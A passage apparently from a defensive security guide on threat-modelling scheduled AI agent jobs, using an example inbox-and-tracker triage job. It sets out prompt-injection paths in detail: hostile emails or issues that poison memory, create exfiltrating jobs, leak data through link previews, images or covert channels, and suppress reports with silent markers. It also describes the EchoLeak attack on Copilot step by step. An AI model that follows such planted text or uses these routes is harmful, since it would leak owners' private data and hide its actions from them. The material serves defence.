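Maloyan and Namiot also ran a small test of the last step. They gave an unnamed advanced model the saved note, the owner's request and OpenClaw's own warning about external content. In 19 of 20 attempts, the model produced a valid job that sent its results to the attacker's address. In a two-stage version, it did so in 7 of 10. The model was doing what the owner had asked, so these results are weak evidence about its general resistance to attack. They do suggest that a warning in the model's context isn't enough when the owner unknowingly asks for the harmful job.

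### A gate that checks where an action came from

Maloyan and Namiot propose a provenance gate, which is software outside the model that tracks where information came from and uses this to allow or refuse actions. It works in five steps.

1. **Label what comes in.** When an email, message or web page arrives, the software records its channel, sender and device. The model can't change this label.
2. **Keep the labels on anything the agent makes.** If the agent writes a note based on an email and a web page, the note gets the labels of both. When a later session loads the note, the labels come with it. Rewording the text doesn't remove them.
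3. **Collect the sources of each action.** Before the agent creates a job, sends a message, runs a command or changes an important file, the gate gathers the labels of everything the model has seen in that session.
4. **Compare them with the owner's list of trusted sources.** If every source is on the list, the action goes ahead.
5. **Otherwise, require approval for this exact action.** The owner approves it on a separate device that the model can't control. Each approval works once and expires after a set time.

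The central rule is

allow = known type of action AND complete record of sources AND (all sources trusted OR valid approval).

To tie an approval to one action, the gate calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the underlying details change:

fingerprint = hash(type of action, inputs, settings, target, owner's device).

If the agent changes the web address after the owner approves a job, the fingerprint no longer matches and the gate refuses. It also refuses if it can't establish where something came from, if it doesn't recognise the type of action, or if the agent has already used the approval.

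In the health-check attack, the note in memory still has the label of the stranger's email, so the gate blocks the agent from creating the job and the scheduler has nothing to start. For a job that already exists, the gate would check each run's messages, commands and file changes as they happen. Permission to create a job or load a skill doesn't cover what either does later.

The gate doesn't prevent the agent from saving a false fact. Monday's line about issue 212 would still enter the memory file, but it would still be labelled as coming from a stranger. The gate also wouldn't detect on Thursday that the agent had left a customer's report out of the task file, because it checks only the actions the agent takes.

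Nobody has yet measured how many attacks the gate stops or how much useful work it blocks. Maloyan and Namiot have written the decision software and 42 automated tests. Twenty-three of the tests check the gate's rules, 13 check that the OpenClaw code they cite is where they say it is, and six use simulated parts of OpenClaw. The software connects to only five of the ten points where the full design needs to observe or stop the agent. Maloyan and Namiot plan a larger study with at least 200 trials per condition and 50 harmless tasks to measure how much useful work the gate blocks.

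The paper also includes a proof that the gate never lets through an action with an untrusted source unless the owner has approved it. The proof depends on seven assumptions, including that no information or action bypasses the gate. A skill that makes direct calls to the operating system would break that assumption, so the agent still needs a sandbox. The owner could also approve a harmful action after misreading a long description of it.

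The gate would probably be a serious burden for the triage job, which would need the owner's approval every morning and so could no longer run unattended. The agent reads messages from strangers in every run, and everything it does after that has an untrusted source. The gate would stop it from updating the task file or posting the digest until the owner approved each action. The owner couldn't approve these actions in advance, because the fingerprint depends on contents that don't exist before the run.

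A narrower approval gate would suit this job better. Ordinary limits could cover the daily edits and the digest, with approval required only when content from strangers would lead to a new job, a changed skill or a new delivery target. The triage job should rarely need any of these changes, so the owner would see few requests and have more reason to read each one.

### Jobs that create or remove jobs

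In the health-check attack, the owner was present and asked for the new job. If a scheduled run could create jobs on its own, a misled agent could create one at 07:04 with nobody there.

By default, Hermes doesn't let scheduled runs create or change jobs, although the owner can turn on a setting that allows it. With that setting on, a job can recreate itself after the owner deletes it, or multiply by accident. If each daily job creates one more daily job at every run, a single job becomes 1,024 after ten days.

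The default doesn't fully protect the job table if the agent has a terminal. A command run under the owner's account could edit the job file or add an entry to the computer's own cron table. An owner who relies on the default should also keep the terminal out of the job's tool list, or run the agent in a container that can't reach these files.

An agent sometimes has a good reason to change the schedule. For example, one that watches for a parcel should stop checking when the parcel arrives. OpenClaw can let an isolated run remove its own job and no others, which is enough for this purpose. An agent misled during such a run could end its own job early, but it couldn't stop the owner's other jobs or start new ones.

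Ending a job early can still help an attacker. If the job watches for security problems, the owner may take the lack of alerts to mean that nothing is wrong. The owner shouldn't allow such a job to remove itself. The triage job doesn't need this permission either, because its work is ongoing.

### Yesterday's output in today's prompt

A run can influence the next one without changing any of its files or settings. When Hermes's continuity setting is on, Tuesday's prompt includes Monday's digest. If the digest quotes an issue filed by a stranger, the agent reads the quoted text as part of its own earlier report.

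The text normally disappears after a day or two, once a digest leaves it out. It lasts longer if it causes each run to copy it into the next digest. Brodt and colleagues describe a similar demonstration from 2024, the Morris II worm, in which a hostile email caused email assistants to copy its instructions into the messages they sent. Other assistants then read those messages and did the same.

This kind of copying is fragile because it stops as soon as one run leaves the text out. If each run had a 90% chance of repeating the text, it would have a 59% chance of surviving five runs and a 12% chance of surviving 20. The agent could make the text permanent by saving it to memory during any run.

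The triage job can avoid most of this risk by passing less information to the next run. To avoid repeating old news, the next run needs only the issue numbers from the last digest. A script can store these numbers and leave out the titles and summaries, which strangers can write.

The task file needs similar care, since every run reads it and colleagues expect it to contain descriptions. If the agent copies an issue's title into the file, it will read a hostile title again each morning until someone removes the task. Even a short description in the agent's own words might repeat the harmful part. A safer entry would contain only the issue number, a status and a link that colleagues could follow for the details.

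### Limiting what a run can leave and removing it afterwards

Brodt and colleagues compare several defences against persistence. Regularly resetting an agent's memory limits how long a false entry can last, but it also deletes what the owner wanted to keep. Asking the owner to confirm each new memory is less disruptive, but people make mistakes when approving them, and nobody is available to answer during a scheduled run. Filters that search stored text for attacks need frequent updates as attackers change their wording.

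The triage job doesn't need to write to memory, so the owner can take the simpler option of giving it read-only access to the memory files and its skills. If the job doesn't need the facts in `USER.md` either, it can run under a separate profile with an empty memory. The agent can still learn new facts in the owner's own chats, but those can also be risky, since MemGhost's emails also worked when a user asked the agent to check the inbox.

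If the owner finds that a run followed a stranger's instructions, they should pause the job before repairing anything. Otherwise, the next run may load something they haven't yet checked and undo the repair. For example, a line in memory could tell the agent to restore a deleted skill. After pausing the job, the owner has to compare the memory files, skills, job table and working files with copies from before the bad run.

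Those copies have to be stored where the agent can't write to them, or a misled run could change them as well. Memory files, skills and the job table are easy to restore if only the owner is supposed to change them. The task file takes longer to restore, because colleagues have edited it since, and later runs may have based new entries on the false ones.

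## Where the output goes and what the owner gets to see

The triage job's digest can expose private mail to colleagues in the shared channel. The owner usually reads no other part of the run, so if someone has misled the agent, the owner has only that agent's account of what happened.

### Delivery targets

In Hermes, the scheduler, not the agent, sends the agent's final response to the target in the job record. OpenClaw's scheduler has three delivery modes. According to OpenClaw's *Automation delivery*, `announce` posts the result in a chat, `webhook` sends it to a web address, and `none` sends nothing automatically.

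| Target | Who receives the output | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Origin chat, where the owner created the job | Everyone in that chat | The owner created the job in a group chat and expects a private report |
| Shared channel | All its members | People who join later can often read old digests |
| Every connected channel | Members of each platform's home channel | The owner connects a new platform for some other purpose |
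| Email or text message | Whoever holds the address or number | A typing error sends it to a stranger, and nobody can take it back |
| Webhook | Whoever runs the server at that address | The address may have come from a stranger |
| Local file | Anyone who can read the owner's files, including other jobs | The file remains after the owner deletes the chat message |
| Another agent | An agent with its own tools | The agent may act on text in the report |

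Nous Research's *Automation Templates* adds GitHub comments to the list. On a public repository, anyone can read them.

Software can easily catch some wrong recipients. For example, OpenClaw rejects a job that names WhatsApp as the channel and a Telegram ID as the recipient, because WhatsApp might treat the ID as a phone number. But this kind of check can't detect a valid ID for the wrong chat.

Other mistakes come from targets that the software looks up only at delivery. If a Hermes job delivers to plain `slack` and the owner moves the Slack home channel from a private chat to a team channel, the job's later output goes to the team channel. Hermes also looks up channel names such as `slack:#engineering` in a directory of channels it has discovered. A channel ID is safer because it identifies the channel directly, whereas a colleague could rename the channel and give its old name to another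 one.

If an OpenClaw job doesn't name a channel, OpenClaw can choose one based on the session's history. If the owner sets the delivery target to `owner`, OpenClaw looks for a private chat with a positively identified owner at each delivery, and it doesn't pick one if the owner's identity is ambiguous. The job still runs if there is no such chat, so the triage agent could edit the task file without anyone receiving a report.

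Even when a job can post to only one chat, the members of that chat can change. The owner may have approved the digest when four colleagues could read it, and a contractor may have joined since. The owner has to check the member list from time to time or limit the digest to information that anyone in the company may see.

A webhook can leak a token as well as the report. OpenClaw attaches the token to its webhook requests so that the receiver can recognise them, and its settings show a single token for the whole scheduler. If someone tricks the agent into creating a job with a stranger's address, as in the health-check attack, the stranger would apparently receive the token too. OpenClaw blocks local and private addresses unless the owner makes an exception, but it would not block a stranger's public server.

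### What redaction removes

Before Hermes delivers a report, it masks text that looks like a credential, such as an access key with a known vendor's prefix or a line of the form `KEY=value`. It does this even if the owner has turned off redaction for the logs. If the redaction step fails, Hermes replaces the message instead of sending it unchecked.

Nous Research says two kinds of secret can still get through. Hermes doesn't remove credentials from the query part of a web address, because login links and temporary download links can be legitimate output. As with tool output, it can also miss a password the user made up. The first gap matters for the triage job because inboxes contain login links. If the digest quotes a password-reset email in full, a colleague could use the link before the owner does.

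Redaction looks for credentials, so it leaves a salary or a medical appointment in the digest. It is also designed to catch accidental leaks, so a misled agent could probably get a key past the patterns by splitting it or writing it in another encoding.

The local copy keeps the agent's response as written. A key that Hermes masks in the channel can therefore remain readable in `cron/output`, and deleting the chat message doesn't remove it. Chained jobs read earlier output from the same folder, so the unmasked key could also enter the next job's prompt.

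### Ways out other than the delivery target

Even if the owner sets the target to one private chat that nobody else can read, the run may still be able to send data elsewhere. Microsoft (2025) lists four techniques that researchers have demonstrated against systems built on language models: images that load automatically, links that a person clicks, tool calls, and covert channels.

Tool calls are the most direct way for a job to send output. In OpenClaw, an isolated job can use the message tool whenever a chat route is available, even if the owner created the job with `--no-deliver`, because the delivery mode controls only what the scheduler does with the final answer. An owner who wants a silent job therefore has to remove the message tool as well.

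A tool that only reads web pages can also send data out, because fetching a page sends its address to a server, and an attacker can get the agent to put private text in that address. To prevent this, the fetching tool in Claude's chat product opens only exact addresses that the user typed or that the companion search tool returned (Willison, 2026). Willison also reports that Ayush Paul found a hole in this design, published in July 2026. A scheduled job can have a tighter rule, because its owner usually knows in advance which sites it needs. The triage job needs its mailbox, tracker, repository and chat service, but not a general web tool.

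A covert channel leaks information through an action that looks normal. In Microsoft's example, an attacker learns one bit by observing whether the agent calls a tool. If the task repository is public, a misled triage agent could answer one yes-or-no question each morning by either changing a certain task or leaving it alone. Twenty runs could distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to reveal a six-digit code. This is slow and requires the agent to follow the attacker's instructions every day, so an attacker is more likely to try leaking data through a link or an image.

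A link in a chat message can leak data even if nobody clicks it. When someone posts a link, Slack, Telegram and Discord may fetch the page to show its title and a picture. If an attacker gets the agent to post a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, that fetch sends the data to the attacker. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw's default Telegram settings allowed this, and PromptArmor's test site logged a preview request containing a name and an access key. The owner can turn previews off by setting `linkPreview` to `false` in OpenClaw's Telegram settings. Willison (2024) cites the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that apps can also turn off previews for each message they post to Slack.

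### EchoLeak

EchoLeak is a well-documented case of a leak through an image that the recipient's software loads. Researchers at the company Aim Security found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from a user's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe how the attack worked:

1. The attacker emailed an employee. The hidden instructions read like a business request to a person, so Microsoft's injection classifier didn't flag them. They also told Copilot not to mention the email.
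2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about internal matters, and Copilot retrieved the email along with company documents.
3. Copilot's answer included an image whose web address contained confidential data. Copilot's filter removed ordinary links to outside sites but missed a form of Markdown in which the address stands apart from the link text.
4. The employee's app tried to load the image. Its security policy blocked unknown sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received. The attacker routed the request through that service, which passed the data on.

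The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. Aim Security reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure on 11 June. SC Media reports a critical severity score of 9.3. It also cites Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw outside research and that users didn't need to do anything.

Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips incoming outside content of embedded images and the kind of link that had been missed. Microsoft describes a broader policy of blocking outbound channels, so that an injection that gets past the other defences still can't send anything out. It applied this policy to images after an earlier report from Rehberger, and then to certain untrusted links.

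Blocking the routes by which data can leave is more dependable than detecting hostile text, but the block has to cover every variant of those routes. EchoLeak got past an existing link filter and list of approved sites. Approving the Teams service's address approved everything the service could do, which was also the problem with the approved address in the Claude Cowork incident. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* describes another form of the problem, a 2026 flaw in which text in a link could make Copilot search the user's data and put it into outgoing requests. Microsoft has fixed this flaw too, and there are no reports of attacks using it.

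Reddy and Gujral worked from public accounts and didn't reproduce the attack. Their table of which defences would have stopped which step is theoretical, although their text once refers to "our tests". They expect that strict limits on what the user's app may load would have prevented the automatic leak, but that marking outside text as untrusted wouldn't have.

The triage job would be easier to attack this way in one respect, because its agent reads new mail every weekday at 07:00, while the EchoLeak attacker had to wait for the employee to ask a suitable question. The job's owner also can't change how colleagues' chat apps load images, whereas Microsoft could change both Copilot and the apps that show its answers.

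The owner can use a script to control what the message contains before posting it. The agent could return issue numbers and short descriptions, and the script could build each link from the issue number, remove all other URLs and images, and post the result with previews off. This prevents images and links from leaking data to outsiders. The descriptions could still reveal something from the owner's mail to colleagues, so it is safer to send the mail summary to the owner and only the tracker summary to the channel.

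### When another agent receives the report

Hermes has a delivery target called `bot-chat`, which sends a job's output to the main chat of an agent profile on the same machine. For example, `bot-chat:research` sends the output to a profile named "research". The agent receives it as an incoming message, acts on anything that seems to need action, and replies in its own chat. The "all" target never includes these chats, so the owner has to choose `bot-chat` explicitly.

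As with chained jobs, a stranger's text can look like the owner's output, and here it may reach tools that the first job doesn't have. If the owner denies the triage job a terminal but sends its digest to an agent that has one, a hostile issue quoted in the digest could still lead that agent to run a terminal command. A report that contains only issue numbers and statuses avoids this.

The first job's record shows little about what happens next. According to Nous Research, a status of `ok` for this kind of delivery can mean only that the receiving side accepted the message. To find out what the second agent did, the owner has to check that agent's records.

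Delivering the report to an ordinary chat can also put it in an agent's context. OpenClaw adds an announced result to the receiving chat's history so that the agent there can answer questions about it. If a colleague asks about the second item in the digest, that agent processes the whole digest, including text from strangers.

Hermes keeps deliveries out of the chat's history by default. If someone replies to one, Hermes quotes the report to the agent and marks it as a past scheduled delivery, so that the agent doesn't treat its action items as new requests. Hermes adds this marker only to reports with its standard header and footer, so an owner who removes these for a tidier digest also loses the protection.

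By default, if a job created in a conversation keeps failing and would normally send an alert to a chat, OpenClaw first sends a repair request to that conversation. The agent there may edit the script or instruction file that the job uses, and add a one-line note. The request includes the job's last error, which could contain text from outside. OpenClaw marks this text as untrusted and withholds owner-only tools, so the agent can't change the job itself, but it can change files that the next run will read. A job created at the command line has no conversation attached, so OpenClaw sends a plain alert instead.

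### Silent results

A job that checks a server every ten minutes would annoy its owner if it sent a message each time the server was fine. Hermes therefore lets the agent answer `[SILENT]`, which stops the delivery but keeps a local copy. In OpenClaw, `NO_REPLY` suppresses a text message in the same way, and the agent returns `HEARTBEAT_OK` to the scheduler when a heartbeat finds nothing to report.

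These markers let a misled agent report nothing. An attacker who gets the triage agent to close a task and answer `[SILENT]` doesn't need to make it write a convincing digest. Hermes records the run as successful. OpenClaw records why it sent no message but raises no failure alert.

A stranger might stop a digest from being delivered without misleading the agent. In Nous Research's documentation, the guide to scheduled tasks states that Hermes suppresses delivery if the final response contains the marker, but the page on the scheduler's internals calls the marker a prefix. If the guide is right, an issue with the marker in its title could block any digest that quotes the title. The owner can test this with a harmless issue before relying on the digest.

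The triage job's prompt can require a digest every weekday, even when nothing is new, so that the owner can treat a missing one as a warning. For a monitoring job, a separate script could count the checks in the run history and send the owner the total each day. The owner would then notice if the checks stopped, although a misled agent could still hide what it found in any one of them.

### What a success status means

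Hermes and OpenClaw both record whether a run worked and whether its output arrived. Neither can judge whether the agent did the right thing.

| What happened | Hermes records | OpenClaw records |
|---|---|---|
| The agent closed the wrong task and delivered a normal digest | `ok` | `ok`, completion succeeded |
| The agent wrote that it couldn't do the work | `ok`, unless the answer starts with the failure marker | `ok`, completion succeeded |
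| The agent returned a silent marker | `ok` | `ok`, with the reason for the missing message |
| The digest didn't reach the channel | `delivery_failed` | `ok`, completion failed |
| The digest may or may not have gone out | `delivery_failed`, with a note that the outcome is unknown | `ok`, completion unknown |
| The model's provider failed | `error` | `error` |

For the second row, OpenClaw states explicitly that its scheduler doesn't check the agent's prose for signs of failure, so an answer that reports a blocked task counts as a successful run. This avoids false alarms when a digest merely mentions a failure, but the owner has to read the answer to learn that a task was blocked.

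Hermes also marks a delivery as unverified if the chat service confirms the message without returning a message ID or similar evidence. Nous Research names Slack among the connections that respond this way. If the triage job posts to Slack, its owner could see this warning after every run and learn to ignore it.

### A record that doesn't depend on the agent

To find out what a run really did, the owner needs a record written by software outside the model. Reddy and Gujral recommend logging prompts, sources and outgoing data. For a scheduled job with skills and write access, the record should also cover the changes the job made and the permissions that allowed them.

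| What to record | What the owner can check | Where the record can come from |
|---|---|---|
| Messages and issues read | What the agent had seen before a bad action | Logs of the mail and tracker tools |
| Tool calls, with their inputs and results | What the agent did, and in what order | The agent software's session record |
| Destinations | Every server, chat and address that received something | A network proxy and the chat service |
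| Files changed | Whether the run changed anything besides the task file | Git history and a comparison with earlier copies |
| Skill, prompt and model versions | Whether the instructions changed after the last good run | A script that takes hashes before the agent starts |
| Approvals | Who allowed a risky action, or which standing grant did | The approval system |

OpenClaw already keeps part of this. The owner can open the transcript of a specific run from the run history, and a separate log records administrators' changes to jobs. But by default, OpenClaw keeps the history of finished runs for seven days and removes the session entries of isolated runs after 24 hours, so Friday's entry could be gone by Monday. A wrongly closed task may go unnoticed for weeks, so the owner should lengthen these periods or copy the records elsewhere.

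Hermes keeps each run's final answer alongside its ledger of attempts. If it can't write to its job store, for example because the disk is full, it skips jobs whose runs it couldn't record. Skipping them is mainly meant to prevent duplicate runs after the problem is over, but it also prevents unrecorded runs.

The record belongs somewhere the agent can't write, like the clean copies of the memory files and skills. Read access also needs to be restricted, because the inputs and results of tool calls can contain private mail and credentials from the run.

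Few owners will read a full log every morning. A short script could reduce it to one line under the digest with the number of emails and issues read, the tasks changed, and the servers contacted. After a few weeks, the owner would know what an ordinary run looks like. If the triage job contacted a fifth server or changed 12 tasks, the line would show it even if the agent's own summary didn't.

### Failure alerts

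By default, OpenClaw sends an alert after two failures in a row if it has a destination for it. It uses the destination in the job's alert settings or, if none is set, the chat that normally receives the results. For the triage job, that chat is the shared channel, where the owner may assume a colleague is dealing with the problem. The owner can set a private chat as the failure destination instead.

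OpenClaw gives only a general cause in chat alerts and keeps commands, file paths and detailed errors in its own history. A failure webhook carries the raw error, so its receiver needs to be as trustworthy as the people allowed to read the logs.

Both systems hold back repeated alerts. OpenClaw treats repeated failures with the same cause as one incident and doesn't send the alert again, even after a restart. If the triage job fails every weekday for the same reason, the owner gets an alert or a repair request on the second day, then might hear nothing more until OpenClaw disables the job at the tenth failure, at the end of the second week. An owner who misses the first message can lose nearly two weeks of digests.

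Hermes sends an alert the first time a job fails with a given error and a reminder if the error persists after six hours. A job that runs once a day should therefore produce an alert for each failed run. The owner can permanently silence an error by acknowledging it. Hermes then stays silent even if the error returns months later, after many successful runs, so an owner should acknowledge only errors that never matter.

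Suppressing alerts is reasonable for a job that runs every five minutes, because people stop reading alerts that arrive 288 times a day. A job that runs once a day can alert its owner to every failure without overwhelming them. OpenClaw allows this with the job's `--failure-alert-after` setting, although it still treats repeats of the same failure as one incident.

None of these alerts fires when a run follows a stranger's instructions without an error. The owner can add alerts that do, based on the independent record. For example, a script could send a private message if a run contacts a new server, changes more than ten tasks or hasn't posted a digest by 07:30.

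### Pausing and cancelling

An owner who sees something odd at 07:05 needs to stop the current run and prevent the next one. Hermes has a separate command for each. `hermes cron cancel` sends the current run a stop request but leaves the schedule in place, while `hermes cron pause` prevents future runs but lets the current one continue. `hermes cron remove` does both and deletes the job. A cancelled run sends no failure notice, so colleagues won't learn from the channel that anything happened.

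Cancelling has no effect once the agent has finished. Hermes then has the digest in a delivery queue, and it can still go out.

`hermes pause` without a job name stops all scheduled runs from starting, which is useful if the owner doesn't know which job caused the damage. It doesn't stop runs already in progress, and someone can still start a job by hand. In OpenClaw, `openclaw automations disable` stops one job's schedule, and setting `cron.enabled` to `false` turns off the scheduler.

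If the owner suspects an attack, they should also check for leftover background processes and revoke the job's tokens at the mail, repository and chat services. They should then test that the old tokens no longer work, because the Cline project revoked the wrong token and believed it was safe.

Resuming the job can repeat the problem. If a Hermes job missed a run while it was paused, it normally runs as soon as the owner resumes it. The agent would then read the same inbox, so the owner should remove the hostile email first. Turning off catch-up runs doesn't prevent this if the owner resumes the job within two hours of its usual time, because Hermes still treats that run as late rather than missed.

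## How to combine the answers, with one job worked through

The five questions cover one job at a time, so an owner first has to know which jobs exist. The owner then has to read the answers together, because the worst outcomes for the triage job come from permissions that look harmless on their own.

### Finding the jobs

Agent platforms can list their own scheduled jobs, with `hermes cron list` in Hermes and `openclaw automations list` in OpenClaw. A list of names is not enough for a threat model. If the owner asks an OpenClaw agent which jobs exist, the agent gets a short summary of each, with its name, schedule type and last status, but not its prompt, tools or delivery target. OpenClaw has separate commands that print a job's full definition and the chat its output would currently go to. It also moved its jobs from a JSON file into a database in 2026, so an old copy of that file may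 not match the current jobs.

Jobs outside the platform are harder to find. Levi points out that anyone can put a command-line agent into a crontab, and its sessions then appear on the agent's platform as ordinary ones, with nothing to mark them as scheduled. He presents no test of this, but it is plausible because cron starts the agent with the same command a person would type. Such jobs do exist, and OpenClaw has instructions for people who start its agent from the system's own cron, including how to kill a run that won't stop.

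The owner therefore has to look on each machine. On Linux this means checking every user's crontab, the system-wide cron folders and the systemd timers, and on Windows the Task Scheduler. Searching these for the names of agent programs misses some jobs, because a crontab line may call a script named `morning.sh` that starts the agent. The model provider's usage records can help find these jobs, since a session that begins at exactly 07:00 every weekday was probably started by a scheduler.

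Each job in the inventory needs a named owner and a review date. Levi found no scheduler that sets an expiry date, so the inventory has to record the date. If the date passes or the owner leaves, he recommends retiring the job by default.

### Why single permissions mislead

With all four of its permissions, the triage agent can read a contract and post it to the team channel because a stranger wrote an issue instructing it to. Someone who reviews each permission separately would probably approve them all, since reading mail changes nothing, the tracker is public, the task file has a history, and posting to a team channel is routine. Every call the agent makes uses a valid credential. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the general point that a valid credential may let an agent in without establishing which actions anyone has authorised.

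Averaging the scores hides the same problem. Levi assesses a job on six points: inputs, privileges, side effects, oversight, cadence and lifecycle. Suppose an owner scores each from 0 (safe) to 3 (dangerous). A job that takes strangers' input, writes directly and has no human check scores 3 for inputs, side effects and oversight. If it also scores 1 for privileges, 1 for cadence and 0 for lifecycle, its total is 11. A job that scores 2 on every point totals 12, so it looks worse. Levi would call the first job critical because he lets the worst combination decide the result.

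### The lethal trifecta

The best-known dangerous combination comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, a blog post by the developer who coined the term "prompt injection". An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data,
- exposure to content that an attacker could have written,
- a way to communicate with the outside.

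Willison argues that a model can't reliably tell whose instructions it is reading, so an owner should assume that the model will sometimes follow hostile text. An attacker then needs only a job that can read private data and send it out.

One tool can supply more than one part, as a mail tool does. Willison's clearest example is an exploit of GitHub's MCP server. The server could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests, so a single connection supplied all three parts.

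Willison rejects filters as a solution because a product that stops 95% of attacks fails by the standards of web security. Vendors usually fix a reported leak by closing the route the data took, but nobody does this for a person who has combined tools from several suppliers. Willison therefore tells users to avoid the combination entirely.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison acknowledged this five months later in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), writing that injection can cause nastier harm. For example, an issue can make the triage agent close the wrong task without using private data or sending anything out. The trifecta also assumes an attacker, so it doesn't cover a digest that quotes a colleague's salary because the agent classed it as relevant. An inbox supplies two of the three parts, so the owner of a mail job who tries to avoid the combination can change little except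 where the output can go.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea from theft to other damage. It lists three properties:

- A: the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- B: the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of the three. If the work needs all three and can't continue in a fresh session, the agent shouldn't run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation".

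Meta applies this to an email assistant that receives a spam message written to turn it against its user. Without A, the assistant reads mail only from trusted senders, so the spam never reaches it. Without B, it works in a test environment with nothing worth stealing. Without C, it can write only to trusted recipients, or it sends drafts only after a person has checked them. An agent may also change configuration partway through. For example, it can browse the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

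Willison liked the rule but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can write only to things that don't matter. Meta changed the label to "lower risk".

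With this reply, the rule still holds, but applying it depends mostly on judging what counts as "sensitive". For example, a version of the triage job might read only the public tracker and edit the task file. If the file is just the owner's scratchpad, the job has A and C and passes, but if colleagues plan their week from it, the file is a sensitive system and the job has all three. The owner therefore has to know who relies on the file before applying the rule.

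A job with all three properties needs a supervisor, which an unattended job lacks. Meta concedes that its rule doesn't neatly fit background processes, where a human check is disruptive or ineffective. It hopes that oversight agents may one day do the checking.

The rule also counts properties per session, but state can persist between sessions. Anthropic lists scheduled agents' state directories among the places where an injection can sit and reload at every start. If an earlier session read strangers' mail and then wrote a memory file, a new session that loads that file still has property A, even if it never opens the inbox.

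Finally, Meta says the rule does not protect against agent mistakes, excessive privileges or false information in an agent's reply. False information is one of the main risks for a job whose primary output is a digest.

Both rules work well as warnings. The triage job triggers both, so its owner knows to redesign it but needs the paths to decide which part to change first.

### The triage job as first built

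Suppose the owner set up the job in one afternoon and chose whatever was convenient. The agent has a terminal, a mail tool and a GitHub login that covers all the owner's repositories. It can write to its memory and skill folders. The email-triage skill came from a public registry.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What can the job read? | The inbox, the tracker, the memory files, all the owner's repositories and most files in the owner's account |
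| Which skills does it load? | The triage skill, with no pinned version, and possibly any other installed skill |
| What could mislead it? | Any email or issue, old task entries copied from issues, a false line in memory, or a vague phrase in the job prompt |
| What can it modify? | The task file, other files and repositories, the mailbox, its own memory and skills, and whatever other programs read from the repository |
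| Where does its output go? | A shared channel, the chat app's link previews, and any agent that reads the channel |

### Four paths from source to harm

A path is complete only if every step from the source to the harm is possible with the job's actual permissions. The table gives four complete paths.

The agent can leak mail using only the inbox and the chat channel. This can happen without an attack if a customer writes about a confidential dispute and the agent judges it urgent, then summarises it in a digest read by colleagues who shouldn't know about it. An attacker could also send an email that gets the agent to copy a few lines from another message into a link to the attacker's server and include that link in the digest. The chat app would then send those lines to the server when it loads the link preview.

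The path to an altered repository starts in the public tracker, where an issue includes a supposed project rule. The agent follows the rule and closes an unrelated task. By also editing the settings file that the colleague's script reads, the agent can change the company website. The Cline case is a precedent for the first half of this path.

With poisoned memory, as in the earlier example of issue 212, the agent saves a stranger's false remark on Monday. Thursday's run then drops a serious customer report because of that remark.

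A false all-clear requires even less. A supplier writes that a contract lapses at noon, but another email in the same batch convinces the agent to ignore supplier notices. The digest arrives at 07:10 and lists nothing urgent. An ordinary fault can produce the same digest. If the mail tool returns the first 20 of 40 messages and the agent doesn't ask for the rest, it may report on half the inbox as if it were the whole. Neither the trifecta nor the Rule of Two covers this path, because the agent doesn't have to steal or change anything.

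The ratings below are judgements about this example, not measurements. "High" likelihood means the owner should expect the event within a year, and "low" means it would surprise them.

| Path | Likelihood | Severity | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaked mail, by mistake | High | High, because nobody can make colleagues forget it | Hours, if a colleague says something |
| Leaked mail, by attack | Low | High | Possibly never |
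| Altered repository | Low to medium | Low for one task, high if the website changes | Weeks for a task, a day for the website |
| Poisoned memory | Low, or medium if the prompt asks the agent to save what it learns | Medium, and it repeats with each run | Weeks |
| False all-clear | Medium | Anything from a late reply to a lost contract | When the deadline has passed |

Time to discovery has its own column because a late repair may not undo the harm. The column also shows where monitoring would help most. In this job, that is in catching missing items, because nobody is in a position to notice them. Colleagues will notice an indiscreet digest without any software.

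The accidental leak is likely and severe, so the owner should remove it first. This takes one edit, which moves the mail summary to a private chat. An owner who thought only about attackers might have started with the injection classifier and left the leak unfixed.

### How the odds build up over a year

"Low" is a rating for a year, while published attack rates describe single attempts. If each hostile attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

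1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

The triage job runs about 250 times a year. The two values of p in the table are illustrative, not forecasts for a particular model.

| Hostile attempts in a year | p = 0.5% | p = 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 250 | 71% | 12% |

The 71% applies only if the job meets a hostile message every working day. n is the number of hostile attempts, so a run that reads forty ordinary emails and three hostile ones adds three to it. A small company with an obscure tracker may meet a handful of attempts a year, whereas a popular open-source project could meet them weekly.

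The formula also assumes that attempts are independent, which can make its estimate too high or too low. Suppose one text in 200 always works on a certain model and the others never do. A stranger who picks one text at random and sends it every day for a year has a 0.5% chance of success, the same as if they had sent it once.

Published success rates are lower than the formula gives, as this would predict. For Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic reports roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5–6% for 100 attempts, where the formula gives 9.5%. Rounding could explain that gap, since a true one-attempt rate of 0.06% would give 5.8%. Rounding can't fully explain the figures for Claude Opus 5, which were 0.2% for one attempt and 2.0% within 15, because even 0.15%, the smallest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. The remaining gap is probably due to successes clustering in a few weak scenarios.

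The formula underestimates the risk from an attacker who learns. Someone who rehearses on a copy of the job sends only the message that worked there, so the first real attempt may have a far better than 0.5% chance of succeeding. Once a message has worked, the attacker can send it again and will almost certainly succeed.

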